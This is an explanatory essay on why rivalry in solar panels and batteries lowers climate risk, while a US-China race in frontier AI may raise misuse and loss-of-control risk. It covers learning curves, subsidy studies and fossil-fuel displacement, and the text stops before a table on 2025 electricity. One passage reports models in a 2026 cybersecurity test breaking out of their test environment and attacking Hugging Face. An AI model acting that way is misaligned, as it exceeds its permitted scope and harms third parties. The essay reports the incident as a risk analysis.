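# Why competition in clean energy lowers risk while competition in frontier AI may raise it

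## What does it mean for a race to lower or raise a shared risk?

Countries and companies compete to make clean-energy equipment, such as solar panels and batteries, and to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China are the main rivals in both fields. Each competition affects a risk that no rival can escape by winning. For clean energy that risk is climate change, and for frontier AI it is the misuse of AI systems or the loss of human control over them. Competition in clean energy seems to lower the risk because it produces more of the goods that replace fossil fuels, while competition in frontier AI seems to raise it because it produces more of the systems that may cause harm, and produces them sooner.

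Suppose a Chinese company opens a battery factory larger than any in the United States, and in the same month a Chinese laboratory trains a general AI system more capable than any American one. How does each event affect the safety of someone in Ohio?

The factory adds to the world's supply of batteries, and production on that scale tends to make them cheaper. Batteries store solar and wind power for the evening, and they run cars. If the new ones replace coal, oil and gas rather than just adding to the energy people use, less carbon dioxide enters the air, and the resident of Ohio faces slightly less warming without having bought anything. Something like this already happens on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy research institute, credits China's investments in solar cells, wind, batteries and electric vehicles with lowering the prices of technologies critical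 for limiting climate change. Ohio's battery makers may still lose sales, and its car plants may come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off. Those losses come from falling behind China, and they don't reduce the climate benefit.

The AI system may also do useful work for people in Ohio, in medicine for example. But if someone uses it to design a pathogen or attack power grids, or if its developers lose control of it, distance gives Ohio little protection. American laboratories that fall behind also have a reason to hurry their next system, which could be another source of the same danger. Catching up would restore the American position but would not reduce the danger from the Chinese system, except to the extent that American systems help with defence.

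### Race, shared risk, hazard, external effect

A race here means competition in which being ahead of a rival itself brings a reward, whether or not there is a finish line. Critics of the word often object that AI competition has no finish line. An article on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, makes this objection and adds that AI knowledge leaks quickly to rivals and that few AI products have the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. Even if all of this is true, a laboratory could still gain customers, investors or military favour from a six-month lead. Rivals can also race for a reward they are wrong about. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the AI race to nations and corporations that *feel* they must build and deploy quickly to secure their positions.

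Whether the United States and China are in such a race is a separate question. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the claim that they are partly to technology executives who benefit from it. One of them, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Readers who doubt the claim can still ask what a race would do.

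A shared risk is a danger that harms all rivals, whoever causes it. Companies may add too much to such a risk, or do too little to reduce it, because of externalities, which are benefits or harms to others that an actor does not count when it decides. A battery company has no commercial reason to count the warming it spares strangers, so it will tend to build less than would be best for everyone. Pressure from a rival pushes it to build more, which brings it closer to that level. An AI laboratory gains by reaching its goal earlier, while part of the danger its speed creates falls on others. Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The laboratory will therefore tend to move faster than would be best for everyone, and pressure from a rival pushes it to move faster still.

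Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a starker version of the same split, in which the whole world bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy. It argues that Washington and Beijing therefore both keep developing a technology they understand to be unsafe. This argument holds only if the prize is close to total and stays with the winner. If the Lawfare article is right about leaks, the prize is smaller and the case for taking the risk is weaker, though governments that still expect supremacy may take it anyway.

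Hazard can mean the source of a harm, such as carbon dioxide in the air or an AI system that nobody can switch off. It can also mean the rate at which a harm is likely to occur, such as a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month. The total risk depends on both this rate and how long people are exposed. If the chance of disaster is a constant $h$ each month, the chance of at least one disaster in $T$ months is $1 - (1 - h)^T$.

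A faster AI programme is not necessarily more dangerous overall, as some invented numbers show. A slow programme with a monthly hazard of 0.5 per cent that lasts 60 months carries a total risk of about 26 per cent. A race that triples the monthly hazard to 1.5 per cent but finishes in 20 months carries about the same total risk. If haste also makes developers careless and the monthly hazard rises to 2.5 per cent, the total over the same 20 months is about 40 per cent. These totals assume that the danger ends when the programme does, which is far from obvious for AI.

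### The two dangers

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so warming depends mostly on the total amount people have emitted. A tonne from Ohio has the same effect as a tonne from Guangdong. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that each extra tenth of a degree makes things somewhat worse, and that the targets of 1.5 and 2 degrees are rallying points rather than physical thresholds.

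For AI, misuse means that a person or state uses a system to do harm, and loss of control means that a system acts in ways its developers cannot correct or stop. Second Thoughts compares AI risk to climate change because greenhouse gases drive heat waves, drought and rising seas, just as growing AI capability drives misinformation, job loss and catastrophe. Most of those AI harms also grow gradually, but loss of control may happen only beyond some threshold of capability, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. Thermometers measure warming, but no comparable instrument exists for AI risk, so claims about the AI half of the comparison rest much more on argument.

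Some researchers reject the AI half of the comparison altogether. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) baseless, and concludes that any rational estimate of AI doom should be minuscule. Its main reason is that nobody can give a roadmap to AGI, and that bottlenecks in hardware, data or basic science may stand in the way. That is a good reason to be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't justify a minuscule estimate, because not knowing how AGI will be built is different from having grounds to think it won't be.

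Misuse and smaller failures of control do not depend on AGI either. The same article describes how OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, exploited real vulnerabilities in software outside their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues insist that the models had no intentions and that OpenAI bears full responsibility. They may well be right on both counts, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the intrusion.

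Their own worry about the AI race is that it will heat the planet. They cite projections that AI will use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030 and that fossil fuels will meet most of the added demand. If these projections are right, a race in AI can raise climate risk even if every AI system behaves perfectly, so the two races being compared are not independent.

### Three claims that people run together

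People who argue about races often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a race speeds up output, that it raises the hazard, and that it is bad on balance.

The least controversial claim is that races speed up output. According to Bentley Allan's *The New Geopolitics Of The Green Transition*, China began to build its strategy around new energy technology in the 1990s, and others followed: large Korean firms in the 2000s, Britain with a wind strategy in 2013, the European Battery Alliance in 2017, Indonesia in 2020 and the United States with the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. This sequence is consistent with the idea that one country's lead draws others in, but the dates don't show how much each would have built without the rivalry. In AI, knowledge leaking between competitors may have a similar effect, because a leader's advances help its pursuers move faster too.

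Whether more output raises or lowers hazard depends on what the output is. More batteries should lower it if they replace fossil energy. More AI development could raise it in two separate ways. Systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has learned to handle them, or developers may take less care with a system of any given capability, for instance by cutting short its tests. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on competition between states, is mostly about the second. It draws on earlier work by Geist and Lohn, who argue that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI enables a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. The draft warns that intense security competition can lead states to deploy before they have passed through this "break-in period". In principle, a race could bring a capability forward without shortening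 the break-in period, which would leave only the hazard of early arrival.

Saying that a race is bad on balance is a much bigger claim than saying that it raises the hazard, because it requires weighing the added hazard against everything else the race brings and against what would happen without it. A person can therefore accept that an AI race raises the hazard and still favour racing for its benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but lists some of these benefits: better monitoring of arms-control agreements, faster economic growth that might ease tensions between states, and perhaps new ways for countries to make binding commitments. A person may also think that racing is dangerous but not racing would be worse. Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, sets out the argument that if a safer laboratory pauses,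 a more reckless one will take the lead.

Rendall and colleagues still judge the race bad on balance, because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They argue that the race could lead to war by pushing states towards automating nuclear decisions and by making the balance of power harder to judge. Only war and loss of control are shared risks as defined above, since losing to China harms one side and rewards the other. Someone who expects developers to keep control of AI systems could therefore still oppose the race for fear of war. Hattiangadi and colleagues also oppose the race, but they object to its emissions and dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe.

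### Who has compared the two fields

Allan, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest case that competition in clean energy lowers risk. He thinks it was naive to expect science and advocacy alone to transform the world's energy system, and he wants climate policy to confront international competition and "channel it in productive directions". His examples are countries that adopted clean technology for selfish reasons. In 2022, European buyers seeking to replace Russian gas outbid Pakistan for liquefied natural gas, and the resulting shortages gave Pakistan a motive to install Chinese solar panels very quickly. Ethiopia banned imports of combustion-engine vehicles, and China supported the ban by setting up an electric-vehicle assembly plant there.

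Allan wants cooperation alongside rivalry. He proposes a joint investment body for developing countries, and "climate clubs" in which small groups of states align their subsidies and purchasing in sectors such as steel. He hopes that competition and cooperation together will create a "green spiral" in which innovation and policy make decarbonisation self-sustaining. He grants that green industrial policy could fall short, because it follows its own economic logic and because clean technology does not have a physical advantage in every sector. The idea of climate competition predates Allan, and the Wilson Center's *Harvesting Ill Will* quotes the energy scholar Sarah Ladislaw on "a space race in the climate space". Allan does not say whether his argument would apply to AI.

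Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine that published Allan's essay, comes a little closer in *Green Giant*. He discusses China's lead in clean energy, which he says benefits the rest of the world, alongside the White House mantra that America must dominate AI or China will. He complains that Washington is giving away an advantage in energy, but he does not ask whether anyone would benefit in the same way from a lead in AI.

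*The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* (2026), by Adam Michael Bauer and Gernot Wagner, compares the two fields directly and emphasizes their similarities. Both transitions need trillions of dollars up front for gains that come later. Both threaten jobs, mainly white-collar jobs in AI and blue-collar jobs in energy. In both, one superpower has a large head start and the other protects its own industry in response. The United States leads in chip design, and China leads in solar, wind and electric vehicles. Bauer and Wagner consider both changes nearly inevitable and want governments to guide them with retraining, sensible permitting and a fair spread of the gains. The paper is persuasive on how to manage a costly transition, but two transitions with similar costs can still have opposite effects on a shared risk. The paper says little about that risk. The AI harms it lists are lost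 jobs, inflation and emissions, with no mention of misuse or loss of control.

The Resources article *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because both risks are global and perhaps irreversible, but the AI risk could arrive within years instead of decades. It calls for legislation based on the climate economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. It also says that without federal rules no AI company has an incentive to slow down. It does not discuss why a race among solar manufacturers should be different.

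Few sources seem to state the contrast outright. The closest is the Second Thoughts essay, from around spring 2023, which is mainly about how to build a political movement for AI safety. It lists several differences between the two problems. Many clean technologies are now cheaper than polluting ones, which wins over people who don't care about the climate, whereas safe AI systems are unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe ones. Obstructing progress helps AI safety, though it sacrifices useful applications, while in energy red tape now mostly blocks green projects. Because safe AI lacks a price advantage, the essay suggests limits on nuclear proliferation as a better model than climate policy. Its forecast about price is the weak point, because customers already have reason to pay for some kinds of safety, such as an AI system that does not leak their data or delete their files.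 It is less clear that anyone will pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

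## How does competition in solar panels and batteries make clean energy cheaper for everyone?

Between 2004 and 2019, the world price of solar panels fell by 91 per cent and installed solar capacity grew 173-fold, according to *Ray of Hope?*, a study of China's solar subsidies (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the extra sales gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories and spend more on research, which made panels cheaper still. Governments that wanted the industry for themselves sped up this cycle with subsidies.

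Much of the rivalry took place inside China. From 2007, city governments courted solar manufacturers with tax breaks, cheap land and cash, partly because officials who delivered local growth could expect promotion. Wuxi worked closely with Suntech, and Xinyu with LDK Solar. At first, the industry sold mainly to foreign customers. Germany paid owners of solar panels a guaranteed price for their electricity, well above what other generators received, and Japan introduced a similar payment after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Germany's subsidies created demand for the panels that Chinese cities were paying firms to make, and this didn't require an agreement between them.

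The loop can stall at several points. A manufacturer with few competitors can keep a cost saving as profit instead of passing it on. A tariff can keep the cheaper panels out. The panel is also only part of what a buyer pays for. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) puts its share at 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of most installed systems, so halving panel prices makes a whole system only 10 to 20 per cent cheaper.

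### The learning curve

A learning curve relates unit cost to cumulative production, which means everything an industry has ever made. If the cost was $C_0$ when cumulative production stood at $Q_0$, then the cost at a later total $Q$ is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a negative number. Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{\beta}$. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, is therefore $L = 1 - 2^{\beta}$. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite a rate of about 20 per cent since the 1970s for photovoltaic (PV) modules, the technical name for finished solar panels. That corresponds to a $\beta$ of about −0.32.

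Suppose the world has made 100 gigawatts of solar panels and a panel costs 100 dollars to make. Chinese factories then make another 300 gigawatts while American factories make none. Cumulative production has doubled twice, so if each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls to 64 dollars. If American factories benefit fully from the Chinese experience, they can now make a panel for 64 dollars too. If only half of the Chinese output counts as experience for the Americans, their total rises from 100 to 250 gigawatts and their cost falls to about 74 dollars.

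Even if no experience spills over, an American household can buy the Chinese panel for about 64 dollars plus shipping, as long as the border is open to trade. A rival's progress can reach other countries through knowledge, which helps their manufacturers, or through trade, which helps their buyers but may hurt their manufacturers.

The curve also implies that each panel made early lowers the cost more than one made later. In the example, the first 100 gigawatts of new output cut the cost by 20 dollars. After the quadrupling, the next doubling takes 400 gigawatts and saves only about 13 dollars. Countries that subsidised panels when they were scarce paid a high price for each one, but they also moved the industry down the steep part of the curve.

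### What lowers the cost besides experience

The name "learning curve" suggests workers getting better at their jobs. Kavlak and colleagues checked how much of the fall in module costs came from that by writing out what a module costs to make. In simplified form their equation is

$$\text{cost per watt} = \frac{\text{silicon} + \text{other materials} + \text{plant costs}}{\text{power of the module} \times \text{yield}}$$

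Plant costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation. Yield is the share of output that isn't faulty. A more efficient module produces more power from the same area, which spreads every cost in the top line of the equation over more watts. Kavlak and colleagues filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 prices. They then calculated how much each variable's change contributed to each fall in cost.

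| What changed | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% |
| Size of the silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Size of the factory | 8% | 36% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining change in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute gains in yield mainly to learning by doing, the small improvements that come from repeating routine work, but yield accounts for only 7 per cent of the fall in costs in either period. They credit research with the gains in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use, and judge it the most important cause over the three decades. After 2001, economies of scale were almost as important. A typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 to 1,000 megawatts in 2012,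 and they assume, from older industry data, that doubling a factory's size cuts its plant costs per wafer by about 17 per cent.

This complicates the worked example's full spillover. A rival can copy a better cell design or buy the machine that makes it, but it can't get the savings from a huge factory without building one. Other countries probably benefit from economies of scale mostly through cheaper imported panels.

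Competition can also make panels more expensive for several years if production grows faster than the supply of raw materials, even if the long-run price trend is down. The solar industry once relied on silicon that chipmakers had rejected, but by about 2006 it needed more silicon than they did. The price of silicon surged during a shortage that lasted from 2005 to 2008, until producers had added capacity.

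Kavlak and colleagues nonetheless give a large share of the credit to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices. They reason that a bigger market motivated companies to do research and build large plants. They could not separate private from public research in their data, so they assumed that private firms were responsible for half of the gains from research, and the share they credit to these policies depends on that assumption.

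### Does production cause the fall?

A learning curve shows that cost and cumulative production move together, but not that one causes the other. Suppose unit cost falls by 10 per cent a year because of discoveries in other industries, and cumulative production happens to double every two years. Plotting the two would give a learning rate of 19 per cent even though production had no effect on cost. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper panels sell better. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, therefore objects that learning curves can't separate technical progress caused by the industry's growth from progress that would have come anyway. A government that subsidised factories because of such a curve might be paying for a price fall that would have happened without the subsidy.

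The engineering equation can show that larger factories made panels cheaper, but not whether anyone would have built those factories without subsidies.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues get closer to isolating the effect of subsidies by comparing cities within China. They identified 78 city subsidies in the country's solar regulations, which 43 of 358 cities had adopted by 2020, and tracked 1,718 manufacturers. For the cities that started a subsidy in a given year, they built a comparison group from cities that never had one, weighted so that the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. This method is called synthetic difference-in-differences. If the subsidised cities then pull ahead, the subsidy is the likely reason.

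Chinese cities with solar subsidies pulled ahead of those without them. Patenting by their solar firms rose by about 64 per cent, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city, and the number of solar firms rose by about 21 per cent. The gap was still growing 13 years after the subsidies began. Chinese patents are fairly easy to obtain, but the effect was about as large when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues counted citations from later patents worldwide. Production subsidies, and packages that also rewarded research, had the strongest effects. Subsidies for installing panels brought little measurable benefit to the local industry, probably because buyers could order panels from another city.

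However, cities chose whether to subsidise solar, and some may have done so because their firms were already about to grow quickly. The weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes were trending slightly differently before the subsidies.

To extend their city-level results to panel prices, the researchers built a model of the Chinese economy and ran it with and without the subsidies. In the model, the subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2020. That estimate depends on assumptions, such as how readily a grid operator swaps coal for solar, and on subsidy amounts the researchers had to infer because the regulations did not state them consistently. It is less certain than the finding that subsidies made local solar industries grow.

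Gerarden studies how subsidies to buyers affect innovation by solar manufacturers. He models competition from 2010 to 2015 among 15 manufacturers that made roughly 70 per cent of the world's conventional panels. He measures innovation by conversion efficiency, the share of incoming solar energy that a panel turns into electricity. Anyone can verify a panel's efficiency, whereas a Chinese firm's costs may look low only because its government pays some of them. Firms in the model spend money on efficiency when they expect future profits to justify it, and subsidies to buyers raise those profits.

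Gerarden then removes the subsidies from his model. Without them, the world would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity over those six years if technology had stayed as it was, and 78 per cent less if firms had responded to the smaller market by innovating less. This supports the idea that more buyers lead to better and cheaper panels, but Gerarden measures only one part of that link. He estimates that efficiency accounts for between 3 and 32 per cent of the fall in production costs, so most of the fall had other causes.

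### Savings that cross borders

Gerarden finds that German subsidies led manufacturers to innovate, and because those manufacturers sold worldwide, buyers everywhere got better and cheaper panels. He estimates that 86 per cent of the extra solar capacity resulting from this innovation was installed outside Germany. The figure excludes panels that Germans bought simply because of the subsidy, so it isn't the share of the programme's whole benefit that went abroad. Still, German policymakers who counted only German gains would have missed most of what their subsidy did through innovation.

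Experience also seems to spread between Chinese cities. When one city introduced a subsidy, patenting in neighbouring cities rose by roughly 45 per cent, and their solar revenues and exports rose too. Subsidised firms may have taken some business from their neighbours, but the neighbours gained more than they lost. But neighbouring cities share workers, suppliers and a language, so knowledge may well spread less freely between China and the United States. In a summary from March 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues call the effect of China's subsidies on the rest of the world an open question.

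Helveston and colleagues estimated the value of learning across borders. They fitted a learning curve to panel prices in China, Germany and the United States, and included the price of silicon so that the silicon shortage would not distort the result. They then considered what would have happened if, from about 2006, each country had gradually stopped learning from panels installed abroad. Over ten years, a growing share of those panels would stop counting as experience, until each country learned only from its own new installations.

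| Country | Learning rate | Panel price in 2020, dollars per kilowatt | Price had the country turned inward | Saving, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | 250 | 387 | 36 billion dollars |
| Germany | 20% | 357 | 652 | 7 billion dollars |
| United States | 26% | 424 | 877 | 24 billion dollars |

The total saving is $67 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $50 billion to $84 billion. China saved the most, even though it was also the main producer, because it installed so many panels. If the three countries gradually shifted to domestic suppliers from 2020, prices in 2030 would be about 20 per cent higher if installations followed recent trends, and 25 to 30 per cent higher if they grew fast enough to meet climate targets.

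Like every learning curve, this calculation has the weakness of assuming that cumulative installation drives the price. Helveston and colleagues point out that some of China's apparent learning may have been economies of scale. If American and German manufacturers could have reached a similar scale at home, the estimated savings are too high. On the other hand, the calculation keeps the number of installed panels fixed. At double the price Americans would surely have bought fewer, and the 67 billion dollars doesn't include that loss of clean energy.

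Permits, marketing and roof work vary from country to country, so what a solar installer learns in Guangdong won't necessarily help one in Ohio. Within the United States, however, installers learn a great deal from each other. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* attributes the vast majority of the cost reductions from experience to what rival firms had learned, rather than to each firm's own practice.

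All of these estimates concern solar. Batteries are also made in large factories and sold across borders, so a similar loop is plausible, but the solar learning rates don't necessarily apply to them. Helveston and colleagues think their results may extend to electric vehicles and wind power, but they caution that those supply chains are structured differently.

### When governments subsidise against each other

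Economists usually dislike subsidy rivalry between countries, but some, such as Carolyn Fischer, find that green goods can be an exception. If two countries subsidise steel to win sales from each other, both spend public money on steel that costs more to make than it is worth to its buyers. But without subsidies, markets produce too few green goods, because their climate benefit is an externality.

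Suppose a tonne of steel and a solar panel each cost 100 dollars to make, and no remaining buyer would pay more than 90 dollars for either. A subsidy of 10 dollars on each gets both sold. The world loses 10 dollars on the steel. But if the panel prevents 20 dollars of climate damage to other people, the world gains 10 dollars on it overall, and people in other countries receive much of that gain without paying anything. This assumes that the panel replaces fossil energy, which the next section examines.

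In this example, subsidies help only up to 20 dollars a panel, the value of the climate damage each panel avoids. If rivalry drives the subsidy up to 30 dollars, people who value a panel at only 70 dollars will also buy one. Each of those panels costs 100 dollars and brings benefits worth 90, including the avoided damage, so each sale wastes 10 dollars. Knowledge that leaks to other firms would raise that 20 dollar limit, because it is another benefit that the maker doesn't count.

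Gerarden concludes that governments should coordinate, because each will otherwise ignore how its subsidies benefit foreigners and subsidise too little. Rivalry can partly make up for this by giving governments selfish reasons to spend more, and China seems to have had good ones. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of solar subsidy brought Chinese citizens 1.65 dollars of benefits excluding environmental gains, and about twice that including the value of lower carbon emissions. They also estimate that China could have got the same benefits much more cheaply by putting more of the money into research and less into production and installation. Only 10 of the 43 cities had subsidised innovation by 2020. This may be because officials compete for visible local growth, and a factory opens sooner than research pays off.

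Tariffs, by contrast, protect domestic producers by making panels more expensive. In *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026) find that manufacturers responded to American tariffs by moving production to countries the tariffs didn't cover, while prices in the United States rose relative to other markets. American manufacturers and the Treasury gained modestly, but consumers and the environment lost more, so the country as a whole was worse off. Employment and wages in the American solar industry also fell. This is plausible even though tariffs protect manufacturers, because installing solar systems provides ten times as many American jobs as the whole manufacturing chain, according to an estimate cited by Helveston and colleagues.

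The tools that rivals use matter a great deal, because competing subsidies put more panels on the market while competing tariffs reduce the supply.

A more serious objection to the Chinese subsidies is that they may have made one kind of panel cheap at the expense of better kinds. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, accepts that the subsidies drove prices way down but argues that they also undermined promising alternative technologies. Thin-film solar cells, in which American firms have a sizable share of the world market, may be one of them. A firm with a better design can't easily survive its early, expensive years when the established product keeps getting cheaper.

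Helveston and colleagues take the objection seriously but doubt that Chinese policy was the only cause. Many industries experiment for a time, settle on a dominant design and then compete on cost, with or without subsidies. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe the thin-film industry that might have existed. Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, offer some evidence for ITIF's side. Using firms' patent data, they find that the competition created by China's subsidies weakened innovation abroad. They describe the draft as preliminary and incomplete, but if the result holds up, the spillovers between Chinese cities are a poor guide to what happens between countries. China would have made panels cheaper but discouraged some of the foreign research that might have improved them.

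### Price wars

Prices have fallen partly because producers make less profit. Kavlak and colleagues studied costs rather than prices because a price includes a mark-up that competition can reduce. When subsidised factories compete for too few orders, they may even sell below cost. If a panel costs 100 dollars to make and sells for 90, the buyer gains 10 dollars that the maker loses, without any improvement in how panels are made.

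The Chinese data show signs of such a squeeze. Subsidies raised production capacity about twice as much as they raised revenue, which suggests that prices fell a lot. Cities that started subsidies later gained less from them, probably because competition had increased and mark-ups had fallen by then. When foreign demand weakened after the global financial crisis, falling prices made the value of China's solar exports drop much more than their volume. Producers outside China fared worse. ITIF blames "excessive competition" for the demise of solar manufacturing there, and by 2021 China made 78 per cent of the world's solar cells and modules. American producers of solar-grade silicon, once dominant suppliers, also lost out, but because China retaliated against American tariffs.

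Buyers have benefited from this competition. By early 2026 solar power cost over 90 per cent less than in 2004 and could compete with coal. In 2023 China installed 217 gigawatts of solar capacity, about as much as the rest of the world combined. Firms can sell below cost only as long as shareholders, banks or governments are willing to fund the losses, and the survivors may raise prices once weaker firms close. Prices needn't return to where they started, because the survivors keep the better designs and larger factories. But low margins could leave firms with less money for research and slow later progress, which would eventually hurt buyers too.

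## Does cheap clean energy replace fossil fuels or only add to them?

A solar panel lowers climate risk only to the extent that someone burns less fossil fuel because of it. Displacement is the amount of fossil energy that each added unit of clean energy replaces:

$$d = \frac{F_{\text{without}} - F_{\text{with}}}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the added clean energy, $F_{\text{with}}$ is the fossil energy people use once they have it, and $F_{\text{without}}$ is the fossil energy they would have used without it. Nobody can observe $F_{\text{without}}$, so researchers can agree on the energy statistics and still disagree about $d$.

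Suppose a solar farm in Ohio produces 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year for 25 years, in a region where coal plants emit about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

| Displacement | Coal power replaced each year | CO2 avoided each year | CO2 avoided over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100,000 MWh | 100,000 tonnes | 2.5 million tonnes |
| Half | 50,000 MWh | 50,000 tonnes | 1.25 million tonnes |
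| Zero | 0 MWh | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

The solar farm's output is the same in every row. With half displacement, cheaper power might have led local factories to use an extra 50,000 megawatt-hours. With zero displacement, people find new uses for all the solar power, and the coal plants run as before.

Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so even clean energy that displaces fossil fuels one for one only slows it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, including those from deforestation, which would add about 0.02°C. If emissions halved, the world would still warm at roughly half the pace, because solar panels don't remove carbon dioxide from the air.

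Slow displacement therefore does lasting harm. According to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate, and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 degrees. For 2 degrees, the remaining budget is 1,035 billion tonnes, or about 24 years.

### The case that clean energy mostly adds

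The best-known estimate is that alternative energy displaces very little fossil fuel. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used about fifty years of data from some 130 countries and adjusted for income and other influences on demand. Under full displacement, each added unit of nuclear, hydro or other renewable energy would go with one unit less of fossil energy. The reduction York found was less than a quarter of a unit for energy as a whole, and less than a tenth of a unit for electricity.

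*Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study of 146 countries from 1960 to 2021, also finds that alternatives only partly displace fossil fuels worldwide. It finds more displacement in countries in the middle of the world's economic hierarchy than in the richest ones, perhaps because rich countries already have so much fossil-fuel infrastructure.

These estimates could be too low if fast-growing countries build clean and fossil fuel plants at the same time. If a country needs 100 more units of electricity and gets 50 from new dams and 50 from new coal plants, its hydro and coal power rise together. In a statistical comparison, the dams may then appear to have replaced nothing, although without them the country might have built twice as many coal plants. Adjusting for income reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because countries with similar incomes can differ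 in how fast their electricity demand grows. York's data also come from a period when the alternatives to fossil fuels were mostly dams and nuclear plants, and solar power was still expensive for nearly all of that period.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz reaches a similar conclusion in *More and More and More* (2024). He argues that the usual story of transitions from wood to coal to oil is wrong, because the world kept using more of each. New energy sources also raised demand for the old ones. British coal mines needed huge quantities of timber to support their tunnels, and the car industry needed steel made with coal.

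Recent totals fit this pattern. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that wind and solar expanded fivefold over the past decade, while coal grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 per cent and gas by 21 per cent. However, oil was mostly used where coal worked badly or not at all, such as in cars and aircraft. A solar farm sells the same electricity as a coal plant, to the same customers, so it competes with coal much more directly than oil did. Fressoz's history is a good reason not to assume a transition will happen by itself, but it doesn't show that one can't happen. Britain, for example, where the coal age began, closed its last coal power station in 2024.

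### How sellers and buyers respond

In *The Green Paradox* (2012), the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argues that owners of fossil fuels may sell faster if they expect green policies to shrink their future market. Suppose the owner of an oilfield can make a profit of 60 dollars on a barrel today or 100 dollars in ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the later profit is worth about 61 dollars today, so it pays to wait. If the owner now expects electric cars to cut the later profit to 80 dollars, that profit is worth only about 49 dollars today, and it pays to sell at once. When many owners do this, oil becomes cheaper and people burn more of it now.

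Clean technology that is already cheap weakens this effect, because it cuts demand now as well as in the future. It can also make some deposits unprofitable to extract, which lowers total emissions even if owners sell the rest sooner. Sinn's argument also seems weaker for coal than for oil, because coal is so abundant that its owners gain little by holding it back. Clean energy mostly replaces coal. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* estimates that clean technologies deployed since 2019 displaced over 23 exajoules of coal in 2025, more than 9 of gas and about 3 of oil.

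A related problem arises when only some countries cut their demand. If Chinese drivers switch to electric cars, the world price of oil may fall, and drivers elsewhere may buy some of the oil that China no longer buys.

Buyers of clean energy also use more when prices fall, which economists call rebound. Suppose new solar farms add 10 units to a grid that supplied 100, the price of power falls, and customers use 3 units more. Only 7 of the new units then replace fossil power, so displacement is 70 per cent. Rebound makes the climate benefit smaller, but it has benefits of its own, such as when a household can finally afford a fan. AI may have a counterpart in risk compensation, where people take more risks because systems are safer.

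People sometimes confuse rebound with ordinary growth in demand. The University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* reports that power-sector emissions have kept rising since 2015 because electricity demand grew faster than wind and solar. If that demand would have grown anyway, the new wind and solar farms may have displaced fossil fuels one for one even though emissions rose. They added to fossil fuels rather than replacing them only if their cheap power caused the extra demand.

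### Electricity in 2025

Electricity supply has to match demand, so apart from small losses the change in fossil generation equals the change in demand minus the change in clean generation. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from an energy think tank, gives the figures for 2025 in terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million megawatt-hours):

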